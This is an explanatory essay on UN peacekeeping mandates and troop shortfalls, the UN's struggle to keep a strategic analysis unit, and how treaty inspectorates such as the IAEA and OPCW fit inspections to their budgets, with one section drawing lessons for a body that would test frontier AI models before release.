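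The shortage of troops only partly explains the failure at Srebrenica. UNPROFOR's strength in Bosnia had grown to more than 30,000 by mid-1995, and NATO had aircraft available. Annan admitted that he and other senior officials had been deeply reluctant to use air power because they feared entering the war, losing control of events, disrupting aid deliveries and provoking reprisals against peacekeepers. A larger force under the same instructions might also have failed. With only 150 soldiers, though, the commander in Srebrenica depended on aircraft that he could request but not order into action.

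The residents had no reason to know any of this, and Annan found that they had trusted the UN and NATO to keep them safe. In 2015 the US Holocaust Memorial Museum brought former Council members, peacekeepers and survivors together to discuss the disaster. The discussion revealed sharp disconnects between policymakers in New York, soldiers on the ground and the civilians the policy was supposed to protect (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015).

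### The Brahimi Report

In March 2000 Annan asked ten experts, led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi, to review UN peace operations. Their findings, known as the Brahimi Report, appeared that August in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 21 August 2000 from the Secretary-General* (2000). The panel wanted mandates to be "clear, credible and achievable".

A mandate is clear if everyone reads it the same way. The panel understood that the Council uses vague wording because a compromise can win votes that a precise text would lose. But the disagreement behind the wording tends to return in a crisis, when the Council has little time to settle it. The panel preferred that the Council give a dangerous mission no mandate rather than an ambiguous one.

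A mission's credibility depends largely on whether armed groups believe it can resist them. The panel told planners not to make best-case assumptions about fighters with a history of worst-case behaviour, and accepted that this would mean larger and more expensive forces. It also wanted the Council to check that a peace agreement's tasks and deadlines were achievable before promising to carry them out. Negotiators often know little about what soldiers or police need, so the panel asked for UN advisers to attend peace talks.

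The panel urged the Council to keep the resolution for any new mission that needed a sizeable force in draft until governments had firmly committed the troops that the Secretary-General thought necessary (paragraph 60). It also said that the Secretariat must tell the Council "what it needs to know, not what it wants to hear" (paragraph 64(d)).

The first proposal depends on the second. Suppose a mission needs 20,000 soldiers, but officials ask for 8,000 because they think the Council will accept no more. Governments pledge the 8,000, which meets the condition, and the Council sends a force too small to do the job. The panel warned that officials who censor themselves in this way set the mission up to fail and themselves up to be blamed for it.

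The Secretariat was fairly frank about troop numbers in 1993. Boutros-Ghali gave the Security Council the larger estimate and described the weakness of the smaller one. His mistake was to offer the smaller force as a way to begin the same task. If he had attached a smaller task to it, such as observing attacks and escorting aid, the Council would have had to choose between funding protection and admitting that it was not providing any.

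The Secretariat was less frank once the mission was under way. The day before Srebrenica fell, officials wrongly reported that the Serbs were not attacking. Annan doubted that accurate reports would have changed the outcome much, because many Council members had their own sources. Frank advice helps most when governments are still deciding what to do, and less when they know the facts but do not want to act on them.

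Durch, Holt and colleagues (2003) found in *The Brahimi Report and the Future of UN Peace Operations* that the Secretariat became more willing to refuse unsuitable work. In late 2001 Annan and Brahimi advised that Afghanistan was too dangerous for a UN-run peacekeeping force, and the Council agreed to a mission focused on political and economic reconstruction. William Durch had worked for the Brahimi panel, so he was not a detached judge of its influence. The Afghan case is still good evidence, because the Secretariat gave unwelcome advice before the Council committed itself, and the Council took it.

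Frank advice also requires enough staff. In 2000 the UN's peacekeeping department had 32 posts for military officers at headquarters, while more than 30,000 military personnel were in the field. With so few military planners, officials could easily underestimate a mission's needs even if they weren't trying to please the Council. Annan asked for more posts, and the panel proposed a separate analysis unit.

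### Planning mandates

The Council responded in November 2000 with resolution 1327, in which it resolved to write clear, credible and achievable mandates. It did not adopt the draft-resolution rule, but offered "planning mandates" instead.

The Brahimi panel's rule would have the Secretary-General find the troops before the Council voted. Under resolution 1327, the Council can vote first to ask the Secretary-General to plan a mission and look for troops, promising to request deployment formally once governments have made firm commitments. The Council had already done something similar in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where it asked for preparations in November 1999 and authorised a larger force the following February.

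The United Nations' *Report of the Security Council Working Group on the Brahimi Report* (2000) contains the new procedure but gives no reason for rejecting the old one. Durch and colleagues report that some Council members worried that political support for a mission might fade while the Secretary-General collected pledges. Sierra Leone, then at war, had a related objection. According to the United Nations (2000) summary of the debate, its representative, Sylvester Rowe, told a General Assembly committee that threatened civilians might have to wait months while the Secretary-General approached potential contributors.

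The argument about fading support has some merit. Governments' attention to a distant war often follows the news, and it may be easier to ask a defence minister for a battalion once a resolution has been adopted. A vote also puts governments on record, which makes it more embarrassing for them to lose interest.

But governments that support a resolution may not be willing to send soldiers. The sponsors of the safe areas voted for them, then almost immediately declined to offer extra troops. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Council authorised 5,500 soldiers for its mission there. Boutros-Ghali later reported that none of the 19 governments that had undertaken to keep troops on standby for UN missions agreed to contribute. In both cases the commitment was already lacking, and a delay would only have revealed this.

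Rwanda is also a difficult case for the Brahimi panel. Under its rule, the resolution would have remained a draft while the killing continued, and the Council would have had no adopted resolution to show the few countries willing to help. A planning mandate suits an emergency better because it separates the decision to act from the start of deployment. Its weakness is that the Council only "undertakes" to wait for firm commitments, and nobody can stop it from ordering a deployment without them.

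A planning mandate also does not produce troops. The United Nations' *Resolution 1327 (2000) Adopted Unanimously* (2000) records that Anwarul Karim Chowdhury of Bangladesh made this point after the vote. He had proposed that each of the Council's five permanent members supply at least 5 per cent of the troops in every mission, or some other agreed share. At 5 per cent each, the five countries would together have supplied 2,500 soldiers for a mission of 10,000. The permanent members opposed the idea. Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, denied that his country was avoiding its responsibilities and pointed to its spending on peacekeeping in Africa.

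Their opposition suggests a less flattering reason for rejecting the draft-resolution rule. The rule would have given countries that supply troops considerable control over when the Council could act. It would also have produced a public list of stalled drafts, each evidence that the governments that wanted a mission were unwilling to join it. Planning mandates let the Council look decisive before troops have been committed.

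### "Within its capabilities"

In February 2000, the Council tried another way of dealing with limited means. Resolution 1291 allowed MONUC, the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to protect civilians under imminent threat of violence, but only where its infantry battalions were deployed and "as it deems it within its capabilities".

The limit was realistic, because the Council had authorised at most 5,537 military personnel, including observers, for the Congo, a country of about 2.3 million square kilometres. That is about one person for every 420 square kilometres, even before excluding those who were off duty, on leave or guarding bases. Promising to protect every threatened civilian there would have repeated the mistake of the safe areas on a much larger scale.

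The clause also gave peacekeepers a legal basis for using force. The Brahimi panel thought that soldiers who witness violence against civilians should be presumed to have authority to stop it, within their means. Two Dutch scholars, whom Durch and colleagues cite, objected that soldiers who acted on such a presumption might be disobeying lawful orders from their own governments. Soldiers would not have to rely on a presumption if the mandate expressly authorised them to act.

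However, the same clause protects soldiers who do nothing. The Council wrote that MONUC "may" act and let it judge its own capabilities. A commander whose patrol drove past a burning village could say that intervening was beyond his means, and the resolution did not require him to explain why. The civilians might have fled towards the UN base, assuming armed peacekeepers would help them. The Brahimi panel worried about this expectation and wanted any mission mandated to protect civilians to receive specific resources for it.

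The Council partly followed this advice in 2003, after massacres in Ituri, a district in north-eastern Congo. A French-led force held the main town over the summer while the UN assembled a brigade, with mechanised battalions from Bangladesh, Pakistan and Nepal and attack helicopters from India. In resolution 1493 the Council authorised MONUC to use "all necessary means" to carry out its mandate in Ituri. It kept the clause about capabilities for the Kivu provinces to the south, where it was not sending a brigade. This is probably the most honest use of the clause, because the Council made a firmer commitment where it had provided more soldiers.

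Elsewhere, missions could use the clause to excuse a good deal of inaction. In 2014 the UN's internal auditors, the Office of Internal Oversight Services, examined 507 attacks on civilians that the Secretary-General had reported to the Council between 2010 and 2013. Missions had responded immediately to 101 of them, or 20 per cent. The auditors found that peacekeepers almost never used force to protect civilians under attack, even when they had the authority to. Some missions were too far away or too weak to help. But the auditors also found that some governments gave their own troops instructions that conflicted with the UN's, which is a problem of will rather than capability.

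A capability clause therefore gives an honest account of a mission's limits only if someone has to state those limits in advance. MONUC could have told the Council each month which towns it could and could not protect. Militias might have read such a list too, but keeping it confidential would have reduced that risk. Without a list, the Council could claim credit for authorising protection, and the mission could decide after each attack that protection had been impossible.

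### Longer mandates and smaller missions

By 2015 the Security Council was giving missions a much wider range of work, including police reform, elections, human rights monitoring and help with new constitutions. The High-Level Independent Panel on United Nations Peace Operations criticised these "Christmas-tree mandates" in its report *Uniting Our Strengths for Peace* (2015). Each government on the Council could add its preferred task to the resolution, whether or not the mission could perform it.

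Ramos-Horta's panel proposed sequenced mandates, in which the Security Council would first set a political goal and a few urgent tasks. Within six months, the Secretary-General would return with a plan for later tasks, linked to progress in the country. For example, a mission might start by monitoring a ceasefire and protecting a capital city, and take on police reform only once a government could run a police force. The delay would give officials time to learn about the country before estimating what the work required.

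The Council was slow to change its habits. In March 2018 António Guterres told it that the mission in South Sudan could not possibly carry out 209 mandated tasks. Adding a task is easy because it usually satisfies one government and places little burden on the others at the time of the vote. Removing one is harder because it means telling that government, and perhaps an active lobby behind it, that the subject no longer matters enough.

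Long mandates appear to make missions less effective. In *When Do UN Peacekeeping Operations Implement Their Mandates?*, Blair, Di Salvatore and Smidt (2022) compared the tasks the Council assigned to missions in Africa with what the missions actually did. Missions with more fragmented mandates, which spread their efforts across many different tasks, carried out less of what the Council had asked. The researchers attribute this to problems of delegation and coordination. A mission with many tasks has to direct more offices and satisfy more governments, which may not agree on priorities.

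The finding is a correlation, and the Council may write the most complicated mandates for the most difficult countries. The researchers also linked continuing violence to weaker implementation, particularly of peacebuilding tasks, so the effect of the mandate is hard to separate entirely from that of the war. Still, their explanation fits what Guterres described in South Sudan and suggests that adding a task to a mandate can weaken work on the existing ones.

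More recently, missions have lost money and peacekeepers while keeping the same tasks. Peacekeeping has its own assessed budget, but like the rest of the UN it is short of money because of unpaid dues. In October 2025 UN officials said they would send home about a quarter of the organisation's peacekeepers, some 13,000 to 14,000 soldiers and police from nine missions. They told missions to cut spending by about 15 per cent in the budget year ending in June 2026.

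The missions were cut because cash ran short, not because the Council decided they had less to do. Such cuts make capability clauses more troubling. If a mission loses a quarter of its soldiers, the Council can leave the words "within its capabilities" unchanged, even though they now commit the mission to much less protection for civilians. Firm commitments at the start would not have prevented the cuts. A government can pledge a battalion in good faith, and the UN can still send it home two years later because other governments have not paid their share.

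### What AI overseers could borrow

Suppose governments want an international body to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before their release. Officials estimate that it needs 60 specialists and thorough access to five developers' models, but governments offer to pay for only 12 specialists, and only two of the developers agree to cooperate. The numbers are invented, but the gap is proportionally about as large as the one in Bosnia. Peacekeeping offers four ways to deal with such a gap.

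Officials would first give governments an honest estimate of the full cost. If governments wanted to spend less, officials would cost a smaller task rather than a weaker version of the same one. For example, twelve specialists might be enough to test two developers' models for hacking ability. Governments could fund that limited job or pay for the larger one, but they couldn't fund the small team and claim to have a global system for testing frontier AI. Requiring work to be done "within existing resources" reverses this order, because it sets the budget before anyone has worked out what the task requires.

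With a two-stage mandate, governments could approve the full testing programme now and start it once, for example, four developers had signed access agreements and 40 specialists had accepted jobs. Officials could use the first stage to negotiate with companies and build secure facilities. The mandate should also set a date for them to report back, because governments could otherwise cite the programme as an achievement for years even if it never reached its second stage.

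The third device is a capability clause, which might require the body to test frontier models "as far as its access and staff allow". The auditors' findings about peacekeeping suggest that the body should also have to publish a list of the models it did not test, with reasons. The list would show when a company had refused access or a government had failed to pay. Publishing it would be easier than it was for MONUC, because a list of untested models is less likely to show an attacker where to strike, although details of particular weaknesses would have to stay secret.

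A sequenced mandate would begin with work that needs little access, such as collecting reports of serious incidents, and add tests of unreleased models later. This would give staff time to gain experience and earn developers' trust. But frontier AI changes quickly, and a five-year sequence might reach the testing stage only after the most dangerous models had already spread. For timing, the six-month return to the Council that Ramos-Horta's panel proposed is a better guide than the yearly or longer cycles of most assessment bodies.

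These devices would work differently for AI because peacekeepers need troops, whereas AI overseers need access and expertise. Many countries can supply troops, so when richer countries declined to send soldiers to Ituri, the UN could turn to Bangladesh, Nepal and Uruguay. But if a developer refuses to share an unreleased model, no one else can provide it. A two-stage mandate that waits for access could therefore let a few companies, and the governments that host them, effectively block the second stage. A body with legal power to demand access would not have this problem, but governments would first have to grant that power.

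Expertise is also harder for governments to pledge than troops. A government can order its soldiers to deploy, but it usually can't order a researcher to leave a well-paid job at an AI company. It can lend staff from a national AI institute, if it has one and can spare them. Money would help more in recruiting experts than it does in peacekeeping, where a mission can have an approved budget and still find no government willing to send troops.

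Access commitments are also harder to count than troop commitments. The meaning of "7,600 soldiers" is fairly clear, but "access to a model" might mean a week of questions through a public website, or two months of testing with the model's safeguards switched off and engineers on hand to help. A firm commitment would have to specify the model version, the length of the tests, the safeguards to be removed and the evaluators' right to publish. Otherwise a mandate could enter its second stage when the promised access was nearly useless.

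A small peacekeeping force in a war may be overrun, and civilians may die because they relied on it, whereas a small team of AI evaluators can still produce a sound result about the one model it has tested. The danger is that a minister or a hospital will treat that result as proof that other models are safe, or that the same model is safe in ways the team never examined.

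## Why has the UN struggled to keep a strategic analysis unit?

The Brahimi panel wanted UN officials to give the Security Council frank advice about new missions. Advising on a war that hasn't started requires staff with time to study it, and UN headquarters has rarely had many. Since 1987, successive Secretaries-General have tried to set up a strategic analysis unit at headquarters. The most ambitious attempts failed, but governments accepted similar work inside individual peacekeeping missions.

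Article 99 of the UN Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring any threat to international peace to the Security Council's attention. Dorn (2010), in *United Nations Peacekeeping Intelligence*, found that Secretaries-General had intervened more than a hundred times but had formally used this power to begin only one intervention, over the Congo in 1960. In most new or escalating conflicts, the UN gave governments no warning. Dorn blames this partly on a lack of thorough analysis. He adds that a Secretary-General has a special claim to be heard only when he knows something that the major powers don't know or haven't disclosed.

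### From "clean hands" to ORCI

In 1960 Dag Hammarskjöld, then Secretary-General, refused to support a permanent UN intelligence agency, saying the UN must have "clean hands". In *Intelligence at UN headquarters?*, Dorn (2006) interprets this as a rejection of theft, bribery, eavesdropping and other tools of espionage. The objection would not have applied to analysts who worked only from newspapers and field reports, but the word "intelligence" itself became suspect at the UN. Dorn reports that the standard handbook for peacekeepers still called it "a dirty word" in 1984.

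Peacekeepers in the Congo soon found that they needed intelligence. In February 1961 the Security Council told the mission there to prevent civil war, and its officers set up a Military Information Branch, choosing "information" to avoid the word "intelligence". They intercepted radio messages, questioned captured mercenaries and paid some informants. The intercepts helped the UN stop forces from the breakaway province of Katanga from bombing an airport. The UN did not build on the branch after the mission closed in 1964.

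In 1962, Britain proposed a small staff at UN headquarters to study places where the UN might become militarily involved and to prepare plans (Abilova and Novosseloff, 2016, *Demystifying Intelligence in UN Peace Operations*). The UN did not adopt the proposal.

In 1987 Javier Pérez de Cuéllar created the Office for Research and the Collection of Information, or ORCI. He wanted its staff to assess global trends, write profiles of countries and conflicts, monitor refugee flows and give early warning of crises. According to Durch and colleagues, the office had fewer than six staff.

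ORCI had opponents from the start. The United States, Britain and France supported it partly because it would take over the UN's daily press summaries from a unit with a Soviet head. But that April, nine American senators tried to block its funds. Several senators, including Bob Dole, alleged that it would provide cover for Soviet spies in the United States. Other governments feared that it would interfere in their internal affairs.

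The staff also had little time for analysis because senior officials kept asking them to write speeches. Other departments were reluctant to share information with them. Dorn found that ORCI issued no significant early warnings. One of its officers claimed that it had helped warn of ethnic violence in Burundi, but Dorn reports that colleagues credited others. The UN also gave no warning of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, when ORCI was three years old.

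Boutros Boutros-Ghali closed the Office for Research and the Collection of Information (ORCI) in 1992, his first year as Secretary-General, and created a peacekeeping department. ORCI had never been large enough to show whether strategic analysis could help the UN.

### Intelligence officers on loan

The next attempt had much better information but a weaker claim to independence. In 1993 the peacekeeping department opened a Situation Centre, where duty officers kept in touch with missions day and night. It included a small Information and Research Unit staffed by intelligence officers on loan from the United States, France, Britain and, from March 1995, Russia. Their governments paid them, and the officers could obtain material from their own intelligence services.

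The officers reported on arms smuggling, the motives of warring parties and planned assassinations. They usually delivered these reports by hand to four senior officials, including Annan, then head of peacekeeping. Dorn studied the officers' work on eastern Zaire, where refugee camps came under attack in 1996, and concluded that they had supplied useful facts about arms shipments and refugees, as well as several accurate warnings.

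He also found signs of national bias. One officer in the unit told him that the United States had supplied misleading satellite pictures. They showed a clear sky over a region in its rainy season, so the officer thought they dated from a time when there were far fewer refugees. The accusation is anonymous, but it shows the risk of relying on a government that has its own interests in a war. The UN had no satellite pictures of its own to check them against.

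*United Nations Information-Gathering for Peace and Security* (Dorn, 2001) reported that UN officials declined an American offer to set up an advanced information system for the Situation Centre. They feared depending too heavily on one government and making it easier for the United States to intercept their messages.

The unit ended because of a wider dispute about jobs. By the late 1990s several hundred people were working at the UN on free loan from governments, nearly all of them in rich countries that could afford to pay staff in New York. Developing countries wanted the UN to pay for these positions and open them to their own nationals. They won a vote in the General Assembly to end the practice, and the intelligence officers left in February 1999. The civilians who replaced them lacked their links to national agencies and turned the unit into a resource centre.

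### The Brahimi panel's proposal

By then the UN already had a plan for a replacement, an information unit at headquarters that Marrack Goulding, a senior UN official, had proposed in 1997. Annan, the new Secretary-General, did not create it. The Brahimi panel returned to the idea in its 2000 report. It described a monthly meeting at which officials from ten departments and agencies chose countries at risk and discussed preventive measures. The panel complained that this system "does no strategic planning" and had not accumulated knowledge in a structured way.

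The panel proposed an Information and Strategic Analysis Secretariat (EISAS), where the E stands for the Executive Committee on Peace and Security. EISAS would serve all 11 UN departments, agencies and offices that coordinated their work in that committee, ranging from peacekeeping and disarmament to refugees and human rights.

Most of EISAS's staff would come from small existing units. The panel wanted to merge the peacekeeping department's Situation Centre and policy analysts, the political department's policy planners, some or all of the humanitarian office's policy staff, and the public information department's media monitors. The panel also wanted to add military analysts, police experts and database specialists. The heads of the political and peacekeeping departments would jointly supervise EISAS.

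Annan supported the plan and asked for 53 posts, 37 of them transfers and 16 new. The staff would work on strategic planning and analysis, information management, and support for peacebuilding. They would keep shared databases on conflicts, issue regular updates, alert the committee to developing crises, and write longer studies of problems that no single department handled.

They could also have helped the Secretary-General give governments that were considering sending troops an assessment of the risks, as the panel had asked. The assessment was to cover what the war was about, what the local parties wanted and could do, and where their money came from. A desk officer busy with daily cables from an existing mission can seldom write such an assessment well.

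### What the committees did to it

The Security Council welcomed the proposal in November 2000, but the General Assembly had to approve the posts. The Assembly's Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations, which works by consensus, reviewed the plan, and the Assembly's budget committee examined the cost.

Durch and colleagues report that in December 2000 the Special Committee recommended deferring EISAS and using "existing resources" instead, although the Brahimi panel had judged those resources wholly inadequate. In 2001 the Secretariat tried again with half as many analysts, but the Special Committee still advised delay. In March 2002 it also urged that any analysts already at headquarters work only on tasks from mission leaders in support of current missions. Durch and colleagues believe the committee designed these restrictions to cripple forward-looking analysis.

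Annan had asked for 53 people to analyse conflicts. Governments finally agreed to three posts: a director, one other professional and a support worker. They would assist the Executive Committee's meetings and report to the head of the political department.

Opposition came mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Dorn writes that the movement blocked the reform, but Durch and colleagues write that developed countries tended to favour EISAS and developing countries had mixed reactions. The two accounts are compatible, because a determined minority can stop a committee that works by consensus.

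Neither account names the governments that objected, and much of the bargaining took place in private. The budget committee took up the Brahimi Report on 27 November, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 32nd meeting* (2000). Its chairman submitted the draft resolution only after informal consultations, according to a catalogue entry from the United Nations (2000). The UN does not publish minutes of such consultations.

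Durch and colleagues suggest two main fears. Some governments may have worried that a report on instability in their country would increase the risk of foreign military intervention. This was plausible, since NATO had bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's authorisation. Others may have expected powerful countries to feed EISAS selected intelligence or use it for spying. During the Cold War, some governments had used their nationals in the Secretariat to spy on one another, and the UN was dealing with allegations that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. After people began calling EISAS a "CIA for the UN", its supporters had to counter that image as well as defend the plan.

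Cost was a smaller obstacle than the phrase "existing resources" suggests. The UN was already paying 37 of the 53 people in the first version, and the second version was smaller. By early 2003 the peacekeeping department also had approval for nine professionals in a unit that studied lessons from past missions, so governments were willing to fund some kinds of analysis.

In March 2002, the Special Committee confined the analysts to current missions, which kept them from studying countries where the UN had not yet intervened. This restriction is better evidence of what troubled governments, because a government worried only about cost would have no reason to tell analysts already on the payroll which countries to study. The restriction fits a fear of intervention well, though it does not show which governments had that fear or how strongly.

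### What governments accepted

After the failure of EISAS, the UN built up analysis mainly in the field. In 2005 the mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo set up a Joint Mission Analysis Centre, and such centres later became standard. In each one, civilians, soldiers and police combine reports from patrols, political officers and human rights monitors, then assess threats to the mission's work and predict how the situation may develop. Most of the information comes from open sources and the mission's own staff.

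Their main reader is the head of the mission, who decides where to send people and what to tell the Council. In Haiti in 2006 and 2007, the centre's analysis supported operations against armed gangs in Port-au-Prince. Abilova and Novosseloff argue that field analysis is less political than analysis at headquarters because its purpose is to keep peacekeepers safe.

Some of the centres' leaders told Abilova and Novosseloff that they had all the information they needed but lacked the capacity to analyse it. Others complained that senior managers never gave them strategic questions to answer. A mission can therefore employ analysts and still get little strategic analysis, particularly if its managers want only a summary of the week's incidents.

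At headquarters, the Situation Centre became part of the UN Operations and Crisis Centre in 2013. Eight departments and agencies contribute staff, but UNICEF declined to join. Duty officers monitor events around the clock and brief senior officials several times a week, and the centre can quickly tell the Secretary-General when fighting breaks out. A much smaller team, the Research and Liaison Unit, does the analysis, so few people are available to study where fighting might break out next year. Abilova and Novosseloff describe the unit's capacity as very limited.

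The peacekeeping department's military office also acquired a small analysis team. In 2008, officials proposed a Military Information Analysis Service, but the Assembly's budget advisers rejected it as "excessively complicated". Governments then approved an Assessment Team to do much the same work under a blander name. By 2016 it had 11 trained intelligence officers, who studied military threats to missions, but few people outside the military office used their reports or even knew about them.

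### The intelligence unit in Mali

Governments went furthest in supporting UN intelligence work in Mali, where armed groups were attacking peacekeepers. In 2014 the Netherlands and other European countries provided the mission with the All Sources Information Fusion Unit. The unit had drones, sensors and social media specialists, and Abilova and Novosseloff call it the most robust intelligence structure any UN mission had received up to 2016.

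The unit had trouble sharing what it learned. It relied on a secure Dutch system and NATO procedures that much of the mission could not use. The mission's computers were connected to the open internet, so European officers had good reason not to send classified reports to them. Colleagues were also unsure what the unit was for and whom it answered to. Some non-Western governments saw it as a Western club gathering intelligence on the region for its own members.

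Information was also slow to reach the unit. Humanitarian workers often avoid sharing what they know with a mission's soldiers, because they need armed groups to see them as neutral and must protect the people who talk to them. A unit meant to combine every source will miss some of the best ones if it looks too much like a foreign intelligence service. In 2017 the mission merged the unit into its military intelligence branch.

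The experience in Mali helped produce common rules. A UN team reviewed the unit in December 2015 and recommended a policy on intelligence for all peace operations. The Secretariat consulted governments at length and issued the policy in May 2017. The policy put a hyphen in "peacekeeping-intelligence" to distinguish the practice from what national agencies do, and ruled out clandestine methods.

Even then, governments disagreed about how missions could use intelligence. The 2017 definition covered decisions about any part of a mission's mandate, which some governments thought would let the UN meddle in their politics. The Secretariat removed the definition in 2019. The revised policy allows missions to use intelligence to understand their surroundings, keep UN staff safe and protect civilians. It applies to missions, so it does not give headquarters the forward-looking unit that the Special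 Committee had refused.

### Why some units lasted

| Unit | Main sponsor | Who paid | Contact with national secrets | Main user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCI, 1987 | Secretary-General, with Western support | UN | Little | Secretary-General | Closed in 1992 |
| Information and Research Unit, 1993 | Peacekeeping department and four major powers | The four governments | Direct | Senior peacekeeping officials | Loaned officers left in 1999 |
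| EISAS, 2000 | Brahimi panel and Annan | UN | Not part of the plan | 11 departments, agencies and offices | Three posts |
| Mission analysis centres, 2005 | Peacekeeping department | UN mission budgets | Some | Head of mission | Became standard |
| Assessment Team, 2009 | Peacekeeping department | UN | Some | Military office | Lasted |
| Operations and Crisis Centre, 2013 | UN Secretariat | Departments and agencies that lend staff | Little | Senior UN officials | Lasted |
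| Mali fusion unit, 2014 | Netherlands and other European countries | Largely those countries | Direct | Mission leaders | Merged in 2017 |

Neither good work nor avoiding national secrets was enough to secure a lasting analysis unit at the UN. The officers on loan in the 1990s probably gave headquarters the best warnings it ever had, but they lost their posts in a dispute about who should hold UN jobs. Governments later refused EISAS even though it could have worked entirely from open sources.

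Units that depended on a few governments for both staff and information did not last in their original form. Those governments could supply skilled people quickly, but other countries then questioned whom the analysts were serving. Paying analysts from the UN budget reduces that suspicion but requires the Assembly's approval, which gives opponents a chance to stop the unit before it starts. The mission centres largely avoided this problem because their costs were a small part of budgets that the Assembly was already approving.

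The mission centres also served a head of mission who had immediate decisions to make, such as which town to protect that week, and who would notice if the analysts were missing. EISAS would have had 11 main clients with different needs, and perhaps none of them would have fought hard for it. This plausibly explains why the mission centres succeeded, but these cases can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that missions work in countries where the Council has already intervened, so analysing those countries raises fewer fears about sovereignty.

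Two other explanations are weaker. One is that the major powers wanted to keep their advantage in information. They often share intelligence only when it suits them, but the Council, including its five permanent members, welcomed EISAS. The other is that UN departments quietly resisted the plan because they would have lost 37 people to it, but Annan formally supported it. Departments did withhold information from ORCI, and in 2016 Abilova and Novosseloff found poor communication among three analysis teams on the same floor, but neither fact shows that departments worked against EISAS.

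It is also uncertain how much a better unit would have changed. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, told UN headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and preparations to exterminate Tutsis. Officials there refused to let him seize the weapons and did not pass his warning to the Council. Three of the loaned intelligence officers had arrived at headquarters by then. Dorn argues that a competent intelligence unit in Rwanda could have checked the informant's account against other evidence, such as the flow of arms, and made a stronger case for action. It might well have, but its analysts would still have needed officials willing to take the case to the Council.

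### Where things stand in 2026

By late 2026 the UN still had nothing on the scale of Annan's original plan. Guterres set up a small strategic planning and monitoring unit in his own office in 2017. In a 2019 reorganisation of UN headquarters, the political and peacekeeping departments began to share regional divisions. This put the desk officers for a country in one place, but most of them still had daily business to handle.

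The recent cuts threaten the field analysis that governments had been most willing to accept. Analysts in a mission depend on patrols and local contacts, so they learn less when the UN sends peacekeepers home. The mission in Mali closed at the end of 2023 after the government told it to leave. At headquarters, January's job cuts made it harder to argue for new analysts.

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. His successor could strengthen the small unit in the Secretary-General's office or close it, as Boutros-Ghali closed ORCI.

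## How do treaty bodies match inspections to their budgets?

Governments have paid international inspectors to check on weapons for decades, though they would not pay for a UN unit to study possible wars. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the ban on chemical weapons. The ban on biological weapons has only a small support unit. A commission in Vienna runs a large monitoring network for a nuclear test ban that has never taken legal effect.

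In the table below, the first two budgets come from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) and a budget decision by the OPCW (2025). The other budgets and the larger staff numbers are approximate.

| Body | Legal powers | Staff | Annual budget | Voluntary money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspects declared nuclear material; has wider access in states that accept the Additional Protocol | About 2,500 | €442.1 million (regular budget, 2026) | About 42% of planned resources, if donors give all that the agency seeks |
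| OPCW | Inspects declared chemical sites, and any site at short notice if a member asks | About 500 | €82.9 million (2026) | None in the regular budget, but most of the money for work in Syria |
| Biological convention's support unit | Cannot inspect; collects reports from states | 4 | About $2 million, including meetings | Donors pay for extra projects |
| Test-ban organisation | Runs sensors worldwide; cannot inspect sites until the treaty takes effect | About 300 | About $130 million | Small |

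### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, have no such duty, but they let the agency inspect facilities they choose to offer.

A government first declares to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much uranium and plutonium it holds, where it keeps them and how each facility is designed. It then reports every significant change. Inspectors visit and check the operator's records against the material itself by counting fuel assemblies, measuring radiation and taking samples for laboratories. They also seal containers and check the agency's cameras, so that they don't have to measure everything again next time. Once a year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each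 state. If its 35-country Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its obligations, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council. The IAEA cannot impose penalties itself.

Counting is harder at plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid. There, analysts calculate a balance:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and measures 207 kg at the end. It should have 210 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may have been slightly off. A 1 per cent error on the 800 kg received would be 8 kg, the amount of plutonium the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb, so the balance alone can't rule out a serious theft. Seals and cameras help because they can show that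 someone moved the material even when the measurements can't.

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, according to its report on Iran (IAEA, 2025). It allows more time for material that needs more processing before it could be used in a weapon.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had accepted safeguards before the 1991 Gulf War, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. They found nothing seriously wrong. After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had not entered.

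The earlier inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but had done little to check whether it was complete. The agency could already request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it needed a reason to suspect that site and had few analysts or sources that could supply one.

In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their basic safeguards agreement. A state that joins must also report on uranium mines, research into the nuclear fuel cycle, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles. Enriching uranium tends to leave such particles behind, so the samples can reveal work that a state has not declared.

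The protocol is voluntary. By June 2025 it was in force in 144 states but not in 47 others with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). For those 47, the agency can at most conclude that the nuclear material it knows about is in peaceful use. Where the protocol is in force and the agency has finished a long evaluation, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It did so for 75 states in its report for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

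### Planning inspections state by state

The IAEA used to plan inspections mainly by type of facility and quantity of nuclear material. This was easy to defend as equal treatment, but it meant inspectors spent much of their time in countries with large civilian nuclear industries, including some that gave little cause for concern. The agency now plans inspections for each state as a whole.

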